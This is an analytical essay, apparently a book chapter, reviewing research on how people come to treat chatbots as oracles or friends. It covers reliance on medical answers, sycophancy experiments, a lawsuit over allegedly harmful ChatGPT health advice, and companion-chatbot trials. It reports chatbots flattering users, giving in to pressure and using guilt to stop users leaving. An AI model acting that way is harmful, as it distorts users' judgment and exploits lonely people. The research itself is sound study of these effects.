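*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a description can easily affect what people believe about a chatbot. In the study, 310 people talked to a chatbot about their mental health. Some were told that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had none. Only this description differed between the groups. Most of those told it was caring (88%) or had no motives (79%) came away believing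 it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. Participants who expected a caring chatbot also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

The researchers gave some participants a chatbot based on the now long-obsolete GPT-3, and others a simple rule-based program like Weizenbaum's ELIZA. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3, probably because a fluent chatbot gives people more to read a motive into. If someone expects kindness and writes warmly, an LLM will usually reply in the same tone, which then seems to confirm the expectation. ELIZA's stock responses couldn't do this nearly as well.

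Chen and colleagues' videos were less direct, because they described LLMs in general rather than the motives of one chatbot. Viewers of the companion video rated LLMs higher than everyone else did on emotional capacities (2.15 out of 7, against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but not on bodily ones such as getting tired. To check whether viewers were merely repeating what they had heard, the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and the effect remained. It also appeared in a new sample nine months later.

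Viewers of the companion video saw more of a mind in LLMs than viewers of the tool video did, but trusted LLM outputs less, with an average rating of 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77. The friend belief can evidently grow without strengthening the oracle belief, and a company that advertises its chatbot as a dependable tool may do more to discourage checking than one that advertises it as a friend. However, the videos hardly changed how much people relied on LLMs in practice.

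Beliefs also changed between the two studies, independently of the videos. Average ratings of chatbots' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings of their emotional capacities barely changed. The metaphor study found a similar fall in perceived competence. Growing familiarity with chatbots' mistakes could explain both declines, but the fall in cognitive ratings could also reflect a change in how Chen and colleagues screened participants. They screened by how much people said they knew about AI in the first study and by how often people used LLMs in the second.

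Design can change the belief even without a description of the system. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 online MBA students to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Everyone saw the same products, either on an ordinary page of search results, in an AI-written summary or in a simulated chatbot conversation. Participants then ticked every role they thought the system played, from a list that included tool, assistant, advisor and companion.

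The researchers sorted participants into three groups by the roles they had ticked. In the tool group, the most common choice was "tool". Everyone in the assistant group ticked "assistant" and nobody ticked "advisor", while everyone in the advisor group ticked both. Among people who saw the results page, 48% were in the tool group and 17% in the advisor group. Among those who saw the conversation, only about a fifth were in the tool group, 48% were in the assistant group and 31% were in the advisor group. The summary put fewer people in the advisor group than the conversation did, at 22%, even though participants found it just as conversational as the chatbot.

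So a chat window can lead some people to see a tool as an advisor even when the information stays the same. But the groups overlapped a good deal. In the assistant group, 78% had also ticked "tool", and some people saw a plain list of search results as an advisor. The participants were business students choosing imaginary headphones from a script. None of the systems gave bad advice, so the experiment shows that an interface can affect what people call a system, but not that it makes them follow wrong answers.

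All of these manipulations lasted minutes. People who talk to a chatbot every night get far more exposure, so a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI is a better guide to how attachment develops.

### Attempts at correction

If a description can strengthen a belief, a better description might weaken it. Some laws now require the simplest kind, a notice that reads "you are talking to an AI". It should help people who have mistaken a chatbot for a human, but most people who open ChatGPT or a companion app already know they are talking to an AI. The participants in the Day study would have learned nothing new from such a notice, and Ruth wouldn't have learned anything about her leg.

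In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI had written it, some saw a label saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them. The experiment tested a single written message, not a conversation, but it shows that people can be persuaded by a text they know came from an AI.

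Repeating the notice might make it harder to ignore, or it might harm users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know that it isn't human, so reminders are unlikely to protect them. They also worry that repeated reminders could deepen the loneliness of isolated users who feel that a chatbot is their only support. Their argument draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders, so it shows that this harm is plausible but not how often it occurs. Reminders might also help some users and distress others, in which case an average effect near zero would hide both.

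Uncertainty cues concern a chatbot's answer rather than its nature. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied less on an AI that conveyed uncertainty. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them a fictitious AI search engine to help. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

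The more effective wording was also the more human-like, which is a problem for designers who want chatbots to seem less human. A chatbot also has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, people will learn to ignore the hedges, and if it hedges only its correct answers, it will mislead them. If Ruth's chatbot had written that it wasn't sure and that a swollen calf can have more serious causes, she could have rung a pharmacist without changing any of her beliefs about the chatbot.

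AI literacy teaching tries to replace the user's mental model with a more accurate one. Chen and colleagues' machine video is a small example. Its viewers agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers less often than other people did, but agreed with the consistent ones no less often (87%, against 85% across all groups). They apparently became more alert to visible flaws, but there is no sign that they became better at spotting errors that weren't visible in the text.

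The videos also had side effects. People who watched any of the three were more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities than people who watched none (4.95 out of 7, against 4.47). Viewers of the machine and tool videos were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted, and viewers of the machine video felt more positive about LLMs. Some of that confidence may be deserved, but a lesson meant to make people careful can also make them feel they understand the system well enough to stop checking.

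A longer explanation doesn't necessarily work better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text did not do significantly better on these than the others, and they ignored more of the correct suggestions.

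## When users treat the chatbot as an oracle

When a chatbot gives a fluent, confident answer, a user who treats it as an oracle takes the fluency as a sign that the answer is probably right. Checking then seems like a waste of time, so the user acts on the answer without checking it, which can lead to harm when the answer is wrong. Most answers cause no trouble, so the user sees less and less reason to check.

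Ruth went through all of these steps in a few minutes. But people can skip a check for reasons other than overrating chatbots. To find out whether people overrate them, researchers have to ask how likely they think an answer is to be right, and compare their estimates with how often such answers are right.

### What a wrong estimate costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the estimate matters. A user asks a chatbot 100 questions. It gets 80 right, but the user believes that it gets 95 right. Checking an answer costs 1 point of effort and always reveals an error, while acting on a wrong answer costs 10 points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, checking is worthwhile when

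(1 − *p*) × 10 > 1.

The user puts *p* at 0.95, which makes the left side 0.5, so checking seems pointless. But *p* is actually 0.80, so the left side is 2 and the user would do better to check every answer. The user would do better still if the chatbot hedged some answers and most of its errors were among them. The last row of the table assumes that it hedges 30 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

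| What the user checks | Cost of checking | Cost of errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the hedged answers | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Distrust can also leave users worse off. A user who checked all 100 answers when 97 were right would lose 100 points, but would lose only 30 by acting on the three errors. If each error instead lost the user 1,000 points, as an untreated blood clot might, checking would be worthwhile unless the chatbot was right more than 99.9% of the time. Appropriate reliance, the standard that researchers use, therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, how easy the answer is to check, and how accurate the chatbot is.

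### How well people judge an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between how accurate people believe LLMs are and how accurate they actually are. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see.

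People generally overestimated how accurate GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were, at least on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap for GPT-3.5 was about 29 percentage points; for the user in the invented example, it would be 15. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the models' accuracy.

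Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Ranking the two by the models' confidence would have put the right one first 75 to 78% of the time. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

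The overestimate may be partly due to the test. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people couldn't tell which answers to doubt. All three models are now obsolete, and newer ones make fewer errors, but a rare error can be just as hard to spot.

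In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave lower estimates when the answer began with "I am not sure" and higher ones when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates were considerably more accurate. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

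But better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one. A hedged answer is more useful to someone who, like Ruth, can ask a pharmacist.

Laypeople may find it especially hard to judge medical answers. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated replies by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions a patient might ask. The doctors saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that patients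 might not be most impressed by the best answer.

A decisive manner also doesn't show that a model knows more. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. Two models tuned for decisiveness, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made unsafe commitments three to five times more often than the other seven and didn't score higher overall. Anyone who took decisiveness as a sign of accuracy would have chosen the riskier models.

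### Medical decisions with a chatbot's help

A model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a person will do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both in a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

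When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

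The transcripts show two places where information got lost. While talking to participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, much as Ruth didn't mention her coach journey. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Information was also lost after the model made a correct suggestion, because participants often left it out of their final answer.

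Participants had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which was only slightly better. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A user who saw only one of these replies couldn't have known that a similar description could produce such different advice.

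Some participants seemed to treat the chatbot as an oracle. One explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But Bean and colleagues didn't measure what participants believed about the models, and much of the poor performance came from incomplete questions and ignored suggestions, which can occur even when users don't see the chatbot as an oracle.

The researchers ran the trial between August and October 2024, and current models are much better. It's less clear how much better people do with them, because many newer tests still don't involve human users. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how each chatbot rated the urgency of 112 cases. GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but put only 45.5% of the cases in the right urgency category, and on average it overrated their urgency. People who followed it without question would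 make some unnecessary visits but would be unlikely to miss an emergency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that a test's format affects how many failures researchers find, so these scores may not predict how a chatbot performs in ordinary use.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that acted as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Companies that test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how much it helps.

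One possible remedy is for the chatbot to ask more questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five symptom checkers in the Fitbit app. It tested whether a chatbot told to ask follow-up questions would include the right condition in its top five suggestions more often than one that let the user lead. A chatbot told to ask questions might have asked Ruth about travel. But people in the Oxford trial also often ignored correct suggestions, and even a perfect list of conditions wouldn't solve that problem.

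### When distrust is the mistake

Participants in the Oxford trial would have named a relevant condition about twice as often if they had trusted the chatbot enough to copy every condition it mentioned. This comparison is a little unfair because the scoring didn't penalize wrong conditions, whereas a real patient might worry about each one or pay for a test. Still, participants had correct suggestions in front of them and didn't use them.

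Doctors may make the same mistake. In the trial that Lin cites, access to GPT-4 barely helped them, although the model did far better alone. They can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors, whose work included assessing skin complaints, made 736 paired decisions. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but misled them when it was wrong.

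Relying less on a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people better off. Researchers need to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. By those counts, the lesson about ChatGPT in Puppart and Aru's experiment left students worse off. As models improve, people lose more by ignoring them. A warning that made everyone slightly more suspicious of every answer could then do more harm than good, particularly for people who can't easily see a doctor.

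### Agreement that looks like objectivity

An oracle's advice is valuable partly because it isn't supposed to depend on what the user wants to hear, but a sycophantic chatbot's advice does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and humans replied to people who described something they had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. They also took the poster's side in 51% of cases where someone had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the other users had decided that they had.

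The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. Compared with those who talked to the critical version, people who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. There was no neutral version, so some of these differences may have come from the critical version rather than the agreeable one.

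Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who talked to the disagreeing chatbot used such words about as often, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Agreement therefore doesn't seem to make a chatbot look more objective. More likely, people expect objectivity from a machine and don't notice when it's missing.

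In another of the experiments, 801 people read replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, whether they thought it was a person or a machine. This fits the idea that the oracle belief makes flattery more persuasive. But the researchers didn't randomly vary how objective the adviser seemed, so something else about these people might explain the result.

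A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. An unmodified chatbot behaved much like one told to give examples that fitted the user's guess, so people saw little that could prove them wrong. Those who saw random sequences of even numbers discovered the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often. Similarly, a chatbot could tell Ruth only true things about muscle strains and still leave her more certain of the wrong diagnosis.

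Users may even rate a chatbot lower for being more independent. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When repeatedly pressed to accept a wrong answer, the default version ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time and the accuracy version 81.9%. The two did about equally well on ordinary exam questions without pressure. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions of the chatbot, they trusted the accuracy version less than the default (3.73 out of 5, against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it.

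These people never saw the test results, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate chatbot, and they may have disliked the accuracy version's tone more than its disagreement. Even so, a company that chose between the two by user ratings would probably pick the one that gives in more easily.

### A pastor's lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

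Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need medical attention only after another eight to ten episodes. FindLaw adds that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the clot on the immobility. If so, the advice helped cause the emergency as well as delaying his treatment.

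The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mixed medical advice with religious language. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) quotes one alleged reply: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, Winters says ChatGPT manipulated his language and beliefs because it knew he was a pastor. Despite Jezebel's headline, his suit may not have been the first of its kind, since Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a family's earlier case.

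A chatbot could produce such replies without any plan to manipulate Winters, and the effect on him could be much the same. If he mentioned his ministry, a sycophantic model would probably adopt his way of speaking. A doctor could have checked a claim about blood pressure for him, but not one about what God intended for his body. A religious assurance might also have made the medical advice beside it harder to question.

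His lawyers claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence, an argument related to the laws against chatbots posing as professionals. They also allege that ChatGPT's authoritative tone deepened his reliance on it and encouraged him to withdraw from friends, family and doctors. These are one side's allegations, and they don't establish why he stayed at home. A man who has felt ill for months may avoid hospitals for several reasons, and he may turn to a chatbot because he is already isolated. If the complaint is accurate, he trusted ChatGPT both as a medical authority and because it spoke to him like someone who shared his faith.

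## When users treat the chatbot as a friend

A friendship with a chatbot usually builds gradually. A user tells it something personal, and its warm reply feels as if it came from someone who knows and cares about them. They come back, talk for longer and confide more, which may take up time they would have spent with other people. By then they rely on the chatbot more, so they may be distressed when the company changes it.

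The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Experiments show that a warmer chatbot makes people more comfortable confiding in it, more likely to see it as a friend and sadder to leave it. The evidence that talking to it longer reduces contact with other people is mostly correlational. That contact might have mattered most for Ruth, because a friend on the phone might have heard that she was short of breath.

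People can start a friendship with almost any chatbot. Manoli and colleagues also surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika. As expected, ChatGPT users mostly wanted practical help and Replika users mostly wanted company. But the uses overlapped, and the two groups were alike in many ways. Earlier studies they cite found that about a fifth of ChatGPT users used it for social or emotional reasons, and about a tenth of Replika users wanted practical help.

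*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults about their use of AI, taken before a trial in 2025. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

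### Why people come back

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person. Julian De Freitas, who worked on those experiments, reviews them with related research in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, mainly because people felt heard. During a week of daily use, they felt less lonely after each session, but the benefit didn't build up from day to day.

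Another trial in the review found that texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. Participants had briefly met their human partners first, which may have given those partners an advantage. Even so, a willing stranger is probably a better remedy for loneliness than a chatbot. But many lonely people, including Ruth at two in the morning, have no willing stranger to text.

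In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used chatbot companions to practise social interactions and 12% used them for emotional or mental health support. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. In a study of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but such reports are a good reason not to treat every friendship with a chatbot as harmful.

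The same support can also lead to dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, participants expressed dependence after they described their problems and the chatbot supported them. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This order of events is consistent with disclosure and support creating dependence, but people who already have nobody else may also disclose more.

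### Three trials of about a month

Researchers have to follow people beyond a single session to see how an attachment develops. Besides Kirk and colleagues' trial, two others randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compares Replika with word games such as Wordle.

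| Trial | People | Daily use | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes for 28 days | Text or one of two voices; topic of conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes for 21 days | Replika or word games |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Warmth of the chatbot; topic; memory of earlier chats |

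Kirk and colleagues varied warmth most precisely, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to a model's internal activity while it produced a reply. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 joke, express feelings, claim to have had experiences and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Participants talked to one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, and couldn't easily change its manner by asking.

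Each week, participants rated the chatbot on a scale from 0 (more like a tool) to 100 (more like a friend). Those with a warm version rated it 14.48 points higher than those with a cold version, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. This difference appeared within a week and then stayed about the same. Talking about emotional topics instead of British politics raised ratings by 5.72 points, while giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations raised them by only 2.98. Among people whose chatbot had no such memory, those with a warm version still found it more personalised, so people can evidently feel that a chatbot knows them when it has little information about them.

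The warm versions also affected beliefs about AI consciousness. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher out of 100 on how conscious they seem. They also scored 4.93 points higher on questions about whether AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings, though most participants still thought they are not. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on answers to the questions about whether AI assistants really are conscious. All of these questions were about AI assistants in general, so a month with one friendly chatbot slightly changed people's beliefs about other chatbots too.

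People who talked to a warm version of the chatbot felt more understood (by 10.34 points), were sadder when the week's conversations ended (6.04) and relied on it a little more (2.71). They also felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts (2.47). The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these differences are good evidence that warmth increases disclosure and attachment.

But the warm versions became less appealing over time. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People who had used a warm version were still 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Overall, 23% of participants became sadder to part from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers call this a signal of dependency formation, though it is a statistical pattern in people's ratings and not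 a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version's users also discussed emotional topics with it.

The moderately warm version had the strongest effects on attachment, while the warmest one put some people off. In the researchers' tests of 100 models, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. Sycophancy rose steeply along with warmth as the researchers strengthened the steering vector, so it may explain some of the apparent effect of warmth.

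The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That may be because the political conversations did people some good. The emotional group ended up about as well as people in the other trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group ended up better. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

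Fang and colleagues found that people who discussed a set personal topic with ChatGPT each day ended up slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent on it, than people who could talk to it about anything. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by 8.61 points, but the two trials are hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues compared personal conversations with debates about policy, and their measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. It therefore isn't clear whether confiding in a chatbot makes people more dependent on it.

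In Fang and colleagues' best-known result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. These associations were small, and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to talk for longer. Someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT more and also see fewer friends. Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly, but everyone used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

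Guingrich and Graziano did compare Replika users with a group who played word games instead, and found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who answered said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

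All three trials paid adults to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so they are weak evidence about what happens to people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours, or to the young users whose families have sued chatbot companies.

### Does seeing a friend cause dependence?

People who see a chatbot as a friend tend to depend on it more. In Fang and colleagues' trial, they also socialised less. But the researchers asked participants how they saw ChatGPT only at the end, so the dependence could have come first. Trusting ChatGPT was also associated with dependence, and this link looked stronger than the one for friendship (coefficients of 0.13 and 0.04), although the two scales may not be comparable. Some of what researchers call emotional dependence might therefore be related as much to the oracle belief as to the friend belief.

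Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest that people need company before they start to see a chatbot as human. They asked people how much they wanted company or support before telling them which task they would have. Those who wanted it more later saw more human qualities in Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness itself showed almost no correlation (0.03), perhaps because some lonely people have stopped looking for company. People who saw Replika as more human also said it had affected their relationships with family and friends more, mostly for the better. However, they showed no greater change on a separate scale of social health. Someone who badly wants company may both see Replika as more human and judge its effects more generously.

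Users' need for company can't fully explain their attachment. Random assignment should have put about as many lonely people in Kirk and colleagues' warm groups as in their cold ones, yet the warm versions produced more attachment. They also made people more likely to believe the chatbot was a friend, and warmth could have caused the attachment and the belief separately. The timing gives some reason to think it did, because the belief had settled after a week, while sadness at parting kept rising, particularly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

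To test the effect of the belief itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot for a month and vary only what they told people about it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did something similar when they told some people that a chatbot had caring motives and others that it had manipulative ones, but they didn't follow up to see whether anyone became dependent. The label "friend" may also be too broad for such a test. *Frictionless Love* (2026) points out that research on AI companions rarely distinguishes people who see the chatbot as a romantic partner from those who see it as a therapist, although their risk of dependence may differ.

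Surveys over a longer period suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only the reverse link, with people who felt less connected later using chatbots more. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The link from loneliness to later chatbot use is more credible because it appeared on the broader measure, which is more stable.

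In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, and those who used it for companionship at the start were using it more intensively. This fits the idea that friendship and more intensive use reinforce each other.

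Heavy use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing. But people who were still heavily involved after a year tended to be worse off, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The researchers suggest that the chatbot displaces human company. However, they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the heavy involvement or the reduced contact came first. Someone whose closest friend moves away, for example, may see fewer people and then turn to Character.AI. Also, more than half of the original participants didn't answer the second survey.

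Chatbots may have quite different effects on different people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which covers the research behind *The Rise of AI Companions*, reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. A trial could therefore show no average effect even if the chatbot helped some people and harmed others.

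There is good evidence that warm design increases attachment, and fairly good evidence that people who lack company are drawn to using chatbots as friends. The evidence that believing a chatbot is a friend itself causes dependence is much weaker.

### Feeling needed

Some users come to feel responsible for the chatbot. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, call this role-taking, an idea borrowed from research on unhealthy human relationships, in which a dependent person considers their partner's point of view when deciding what they themselves want. Replika users similarly felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, and that they had to attend to them. Someone who can't stop scrolling through social media may be just as hooked, but they don't feel they have to look after the app.

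The researchers analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. These numbers don't show how common harm was among Replika's users, because the researchers searched for words such as "depression" and "lonely", and unhappy users may be more likely to post. Replika was also much cruder then, combining scripts with a version of GPT-3. Its maker advertised that "it genuinely cares about you".

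More recent evidence suggests that companies can exploit this feeling. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One chatbot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with people from the general population, such messages significantly increased engagement.

De Freitas argues that these messages appeal to two motives, because a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. If he is right, guilt should work best on people who are already attached to a chatbot, and feeling responsible for it should make them withdraw from other people. Both predictions still need to be tested. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially at risk because they have fewer others to care for. Ruth, for example, might cut short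 a call with her sister if her chatbot told her it had missed her.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, propose eighteen traits that could make a companion harmful, and discuss four in detail:

- the relationship has no natural end;
- the company may discontinue the product;
- the companion seems anxious about being abandoned;
- the companion makes the user feel protective.

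After about a day without talking to their companion, one Replika user worried about what would become of it if they could never talk to it again. One possible remedy comes from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, so a child could stop looking after them without letting them die.

Knox and colleagues present the links between these traits and harm as hypotheses. They count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, a companion that relieves loneliness could still be harmful if it also uses guilt to keep people talking. Kirk and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied the chatbot's overall warmth, not its use of guilt.

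### When the company changes the chatbot

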